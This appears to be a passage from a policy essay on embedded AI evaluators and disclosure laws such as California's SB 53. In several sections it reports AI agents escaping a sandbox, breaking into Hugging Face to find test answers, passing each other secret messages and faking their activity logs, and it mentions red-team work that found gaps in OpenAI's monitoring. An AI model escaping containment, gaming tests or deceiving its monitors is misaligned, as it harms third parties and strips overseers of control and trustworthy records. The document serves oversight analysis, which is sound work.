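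The team had three members, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents tried to hide their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior.

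The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team could explain much about what the agents did, but it had no mandate to judge the company.

The team also couldn't query the main model involved, which produced about 90% of the transcripts in the largest set that OpenAI provided. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant the team could only read what the model had done and couldn't test what it would do in a slightly different situation.

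Just before the first visit, METR listed what an investigation like this needs. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changed. At OpenAI, the team read transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

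OpenAI also chose which transcripts the team saw. At first it provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. In a draft report, METR pointed out gaps in this set, and OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search, for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. To check how complete this collection was, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could use this method whenever a company selects their evidence, as long as they have a second record to compare it with.

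Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The team handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI raised the team's usage limit tenfold to speed up the work. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. METR said it had noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't be confident it would have caught them. A team that depends on the company for both the evidence and the software used to analyze it is in a weak position, even when the company cooperates as much as OpenAI seems to have here.

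OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

A footnote in METR's report is more troubling than the redactions. METR wrote that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that it knew a report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims and deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't depend on companies' invitations.

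### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, although it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

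METR's most detailed report so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because AI that helps build its successors could make progress too fast for anyone to control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for using its models.

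METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate drew partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

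This assessment needed more than open weights. An outsider with the weights of every Claude model could have rerun the benchmarks and plotted the scores against time, but the weights wouldn't show how many people worked on each model, how much computing power they used, or how much of the work they left to AI. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether AI had sped up the research or Anthropic had spent more on it.

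The public can't examine much of this information either. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

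Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a better reason than most, because a guide to speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors and could make the risk worse. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic removed only information of this kind. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

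### What a private risk report added

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The two latest reviews are of its August 2026 report. The October 20 review covers misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, and the November 5 review covers automated research.

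For the November review, METR read a private version of the report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

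The public statement may have been literally correct, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. A factor of two was also a meaningful cutoff to fall just short of. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

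METR had criticized Anthropic before getting employee-like access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

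### OpenAI's pilot with four organizations

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has its own task, access and terms.

A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will study whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It will examine whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training data, records of changes to training, and logs of behavior that its monitoring flagged.

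Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their raw reasoning. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish what it asked for and what it got. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment.

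METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within that run and test versions of the model saved along the way. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again. An earlier three-week attempt by METR and Redwood Research to get past that monitoring uncovered several new weaknesses, and they published the results in October.

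Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze what happens inside OpenAI's models. At the start of 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have used such access to a closed model, so this analysis could go significantly deeper than earlier evaluations. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Even if the work is excellent, that makes it closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

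### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Two of the restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one, so if Transluce found warning signs in a similar model, it couldn't publish them. Those findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report. The committee may well act on them, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

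The other restriction covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitor didn't work for part of a training run, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something that would embarrass OpenAI would probably not approach Apollo.

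Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. That is a strong argument for open conversations with employees, because a team that can only request documents must already know they exist.

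OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

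Four months with training records is much more access than a week with a finished model, and a company trying this for the first time has reason to start small. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. The lack of standards is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because Transluce will document its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and OpenAI could have used Anthropic's arrangement with METR as a model. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which should show whether the access gets deeper.

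### More access, less published evidence

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 6 with employee-like access; the equivalent of about 2.5 on the November assessment | 6 from Apollo; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Duration | 6 days | Ongoing; 11 weeks for the November assessment | 4 months for Apollo, 6 weeks for Transluce |
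| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | Risk assessments, including the speed of AI research | A separate topic for each organization |
| Systems seen | Messages and transcripts, but not the main model | Internal tools, research data and private risk reports | Selected models, tests and training records |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in API credits | None, but free tokens | None for Transluce, but free computing |
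| Redaction rights | Any non-public information | Any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Right to describe limits | Scope, terms and whether important redactions remained | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

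The Hugging Face report provides the most complete evidence, even though its investigators had the least time. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can. The November assessment drew on months of work and far more sensitive data, but its readers have to take much of it on trust. The two differ partly because a company has less to lose from a description of a publicly known incident than from details of how it does research. In general, the closer evaluators get to a company's most valuable secrets, the more the company will want to remove from what they publish.

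In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a statement of personal views, Cotra (2026) argues that most of AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for evaluators to verify, although many people want them to do so. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore argues that evaluators should work more like scientists, who come up with hypotheses, look for evidence and publish it. Other scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult questions.

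Cotra says AI companies mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Researchers outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards if they knew what companies were doing. If evaluators publish their evidence, it is also easier to tell which of them are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

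Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. But the November assessment falls well short of the ideal, and METR's list of what it couldn't discuss only partly makes up for this, because it shows readers how much is missing but doesn't let them work out whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

Without the missing evidence, other groups also cannot repeat the assessment, as they could a test of an open-weight model. A group that doubted METR's estimate would need an invitation from Anthropic to check it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October arrangement that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. Having a second organization study the same data and reach its own conclusion would partly substitute for publication,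 especially if the two could disagree in public.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Bank examiners also work inside companies and see their secrets, so Amodei's comparison is partly apt. The main difference is the examiners' legal power. In the United States, federal examiners can legally look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and the bank can't make them leave if it dislikes their findings. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers.

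An embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has none of these powers. Anthropic could keep using a model even if METR concluded that it was too dangerous to use. In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but both are part of the organization it is assessing.

Evaluators working inside AI companies can publish more than US bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. Bank examination can work without publication because the examiner's agency can act on what it finds. Redactions do more harm to evaluators at AI companies, who can put pressure on a company only through publicity. When a company removes the evidence for a finding, it weakens that pressure.

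The comparison is less one-sided on funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its budget from fees those banks pay. So an examiner can be independent even when the companies it examines fund it. Its independence depends more on whether those companies can stop paying or choose another examiner, and banks have to pay the fees.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

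Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered this question with a flat no on September 16, a month before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic socially and financially, too small, and too easy to get rid of.

METR itself says, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify METR's staff under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

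Gyges starts the financial case with free tokens, pointing out that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges then turns to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors invest in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organization that METR split off from, and METR later received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded program at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits this can't be proved.

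METR's account of its funding partly addresses this. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. With that much money from elsewhere, METR could survive without Anthropic's goodwill, although it might struggle to do this particular work, since the investigation at OpenAI used about $67,000 worth of credits a day. METR's policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove, which helps readers judge its reports but leaves the conflicts in place.

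METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. METR has said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish these findings. But in the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that the risk is high and that Anthropic should stop using a profitable model.

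The objection about size still mostly holds. Gyges put METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six evaluators can look into a few important questions thoroughly, but they can't keep track of everything a company of that size does. AI agents can help them read more, but METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that the agents' work needs a lot of checking. Anthropic's other evaluators add some capacity but have less access.

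Cotra's argument suggests a more modest defense of METR, though it isn't a reply to Gyges. If evaluators mainly produce evidence for others to judge, their friendships matter less, because others will soon correct a biased reading of public evidence. This defense works fairly well for the Hugging Face report but badly for the November assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that could expose a bias. The more a company redacts, the more the public has to rely on the evaluator's independence, so Gyges's questions about METR's ties become more important as METR gets deeper access.

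The last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR can't do much about that. METR's footnote about its work at OpenAI shows that the need for future cooperation already influences how it writes. Some proposals in Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but Anthropic doesn't need a law to make access harder to revoke. As Gyges points out, Anthropic could have signed an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

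## Laws that make developers disclose information

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but it can't opt out of a law. A disclosure mandate is a law that requires developers to publish information or report it to a public authority. Some mandates cover a developer's models and safety practices, while others cover incidents or training data. They also differ in who can read the information. Anyone can read a document on a company's website, but an incident report may be available to only one government office.

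### Documents about models and safety practices

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the state's second attempt at such a law. The first, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned the report in which Bommasani and colleagues argued for public disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which requires disclosure and incident reporting but not audits. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

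The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not their weights are open. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework, although it largely decides what the framework requires. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change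 within 30 days, with reasons.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. Smaller frontier developers have to include only basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require either document to cover ordinary harms, so the researcher who suspects a hiring model of bias might find no mention of bias in them.

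A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't read these summaries. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill added this restriction and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

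Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Keeping that version helps later investigators but not people reading the published document now.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more models but requires less public disclosure. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. They must also publish a summary of the training data, adopt a copyright policy and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for older models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more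 than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents.

Under the Act, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for businesses, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

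Wan and colleagues note that the Act doesn't require much public disclosure from model developers. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, only encourages them to consider publishing their documentation. European regulators may therefore get far more information than European researchers do.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow SB 53's wording more closely. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. When Hochul signed it, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says the California law also inspired a similar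 framework in Illinois.

A federal law could override all of these state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Mission Local notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

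### If a document is false

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

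The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be about $300 million. According to Wan and colleagues, the EU could impose these fines from August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

Because SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, a dispute can depend on what a company meant by its own words. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group said OpenAI hadn't put in place certain safeguards that its framework called for against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that it had complied, that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards weren't required for this model. The attorney general's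 office told Fortune (2026) it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make this complaint only because it could compare two published documents. But the case also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that promise little, since these are harder to violate.

### Reporting incidents

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

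The reports are short and give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual summary that groups the incidents together and does not name the companies responsible.

New York planned a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They send these reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

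The Code is broader than the American laws because it covers cyberattacks that injure nobody. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model that the company hasn't put on the European market. The EU also could not yet fine anyone when that break-in happened.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't require a report

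The break-in was the first big test of SB 53's incident rules. OpenAI had turned off its usual filters to measure how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were supposed to reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later.

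At a state hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
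- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.

The first three categories didn't apply because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. These conditions exclude many incidents. For example, if someone stole the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer wouldn't have to report it under the first category unless someone was injured as a result.

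The remaining condition is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each condition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which they wrote in July, before it was public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might simply have used every available method to solve the task. The condition looks easier to meet now, because METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

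The law's exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that the company had planned for an attack on a real company. If the agents did deceive OpenAI, the exception arguably doesn't apply. Some accounts describe the exception more broadly. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Goyal and colleagues describe the reporting duty as covering catastrophic risk outside of an evaluation.

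Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to satisfy. A developer can argue that a break-in that did limited harm falls far short of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. One could reply that a model that hides its actions while attacking another company without instructions is strong evidence of increased risk. Both readings are arguable, and the developer makes the first judgment about its own incident, so the unclear wording makes it easier to stay silent.

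Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires a developer to report only if a model was deceptive and the incident revealed greater danger, but officials often need detailed information before they can tell whether either is true. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account once it had dealt with the problem. They also want regulators to be able to update the rules and demand more details.

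Even if SB 53 had applied, the public would have learned less from it than from OpenAI's voluntary account and METR's investigation. In the required report, OpenAI wouldn't have had to explain how the models escaped, how long it took to notice or whether it had seen earlier warnings. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but METR's investigation covered only June 26 to July 13.

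Mission Local also describes later disclosures of unauthorized access by models from Anthropic and Meta, and a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other such incidents there have been.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, since the bill's definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the definition also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53.

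### Describing the training data

California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation of their training data on their websites by January 1, 2026, and requires them to do so before each later release or substantial modification, according to a CalMatters summary of existing law. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, whether their models are open or closed, and has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

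AB 2013 requires the documentation to be a "high-level summary" that lists the sources or owners of the datasets and gives their approximate size. The developer must also disclose whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, whether it bought or licensed any of the data, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law sets no penalty of its own and doesn't assign anyone to check the summaries. Someone who suspects a summary is false would have to rely on other laws, such as those against unfair business practices.

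The EU's training-data summary follows a template from the AI Office, which makes it easier to compare companies. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed, user and synthetic data. If they collected text from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took, though small companies can give a shorter list. The AI Office can impose the same fines for breaking this rule as for breaching the AI Act's other duties for general-purpose models.

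The researcher with the CVs might learn from these summaries that a developer trained its model on a particular job site. But the summaries wouldn't show which pages the developer used, how it filtered them or whether those pages recorded prejudiced hiring decisions. The researcher would still need to search the data, or have the developer search it, to find out where the bias came from. The summaries could be more useful to copyright owners, because the name of a website may be enough to show that a developer copied their work.

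Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data. In the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only IBM disclosed its main sources of licensed data.

### Measuring what companies disclose

The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data or the computing power used in training. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed their disagreements, then let companies respond. Companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

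| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Evidence | Public documents | Companies' own reports | Reports from 7 companies, public documents for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |

The average fell by about 17 points from 2024 to 2025, at least partly because the index changed. The researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying that its model could generate text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The index also added some secretive companies, such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14.

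Disclosure also depends on whether companies cooperate with the index. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the reports they prepared for it. Half as many companies submitted reports in 2025, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also still reveal little about the topics that disclosure laws are meant to cover. Eight of the 13 companies scored nothing on the size, content and accessibility of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources used to build their models.

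The five open-weight developers averaged about 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35. Most of that gap is due to IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open average drops to about 39. The median was lower for open developers, at 32 compared with 37 for closed ones. The open group's higher average comes mainly from information about data and computing power. With so few companies, neither the averages nor the medians show much about open developers in general.

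A high score also doesn't mean ordinary users can find what they need. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 400 people, 53% of those who build AI products said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of end-users. The respondents were not a random sample, and the questions also covered features such as labels and source citations. Even so, a long safety framework is more likely to help a specialist than a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer.

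### Have the laws changed what companies publish?

There is little evidence so far on whether these laws affect disclosure. Wan and colleagues collected most of the data for the 2025 index between May and September 2025, before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect. The EU published its Code partway through that period. Companies that had signed the Code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher than the others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues think the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed.

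They did find one sign that the Code had affected what companies wrote. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the Code, to its safety framework. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the Code and so had a stake in its success, but anyone can check the match by comparing the two documents.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law may mainly keep those companies from quietly giving up the practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development in certain situations, according to KQED. SB 53 doesn't forbid such changes, but it requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to their frameworks.

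The law had been in force for more than seven months when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The index itself has had a more visible effect. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they kept a promise to the Biden administration to protect their model weights. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed their measures against theft, some because the researchers had asked. Direct questions and public rankings can therefore get companies to disclose some things without a law, at least when disclosure does them little harm.

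### Who checks the documents

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues, however, that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

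The text of SB 53 supports ARI's view. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services collect reports but doesn't authorize it to test a model or demand the data behind a company's risk assessment. The attorney general can sue over a false statement but first needs a reason to suspect one. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, and their reports may be the most likely way for officials to learn of a false document.

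Outsiders usually can't check the published results. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The index isn't a check on the results either, because companies earn points for disclosing information, not for proving that it is true.

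The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was more definite than the private version about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Public readers couldn't have known this, but METR found out because Anthropic let it read both versions.

California may soon require more checking. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the resulting proposals, under which the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and expand incident reporting. As of November 2026, these were recommendations and not law.

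## Laws that give officials and auditors access

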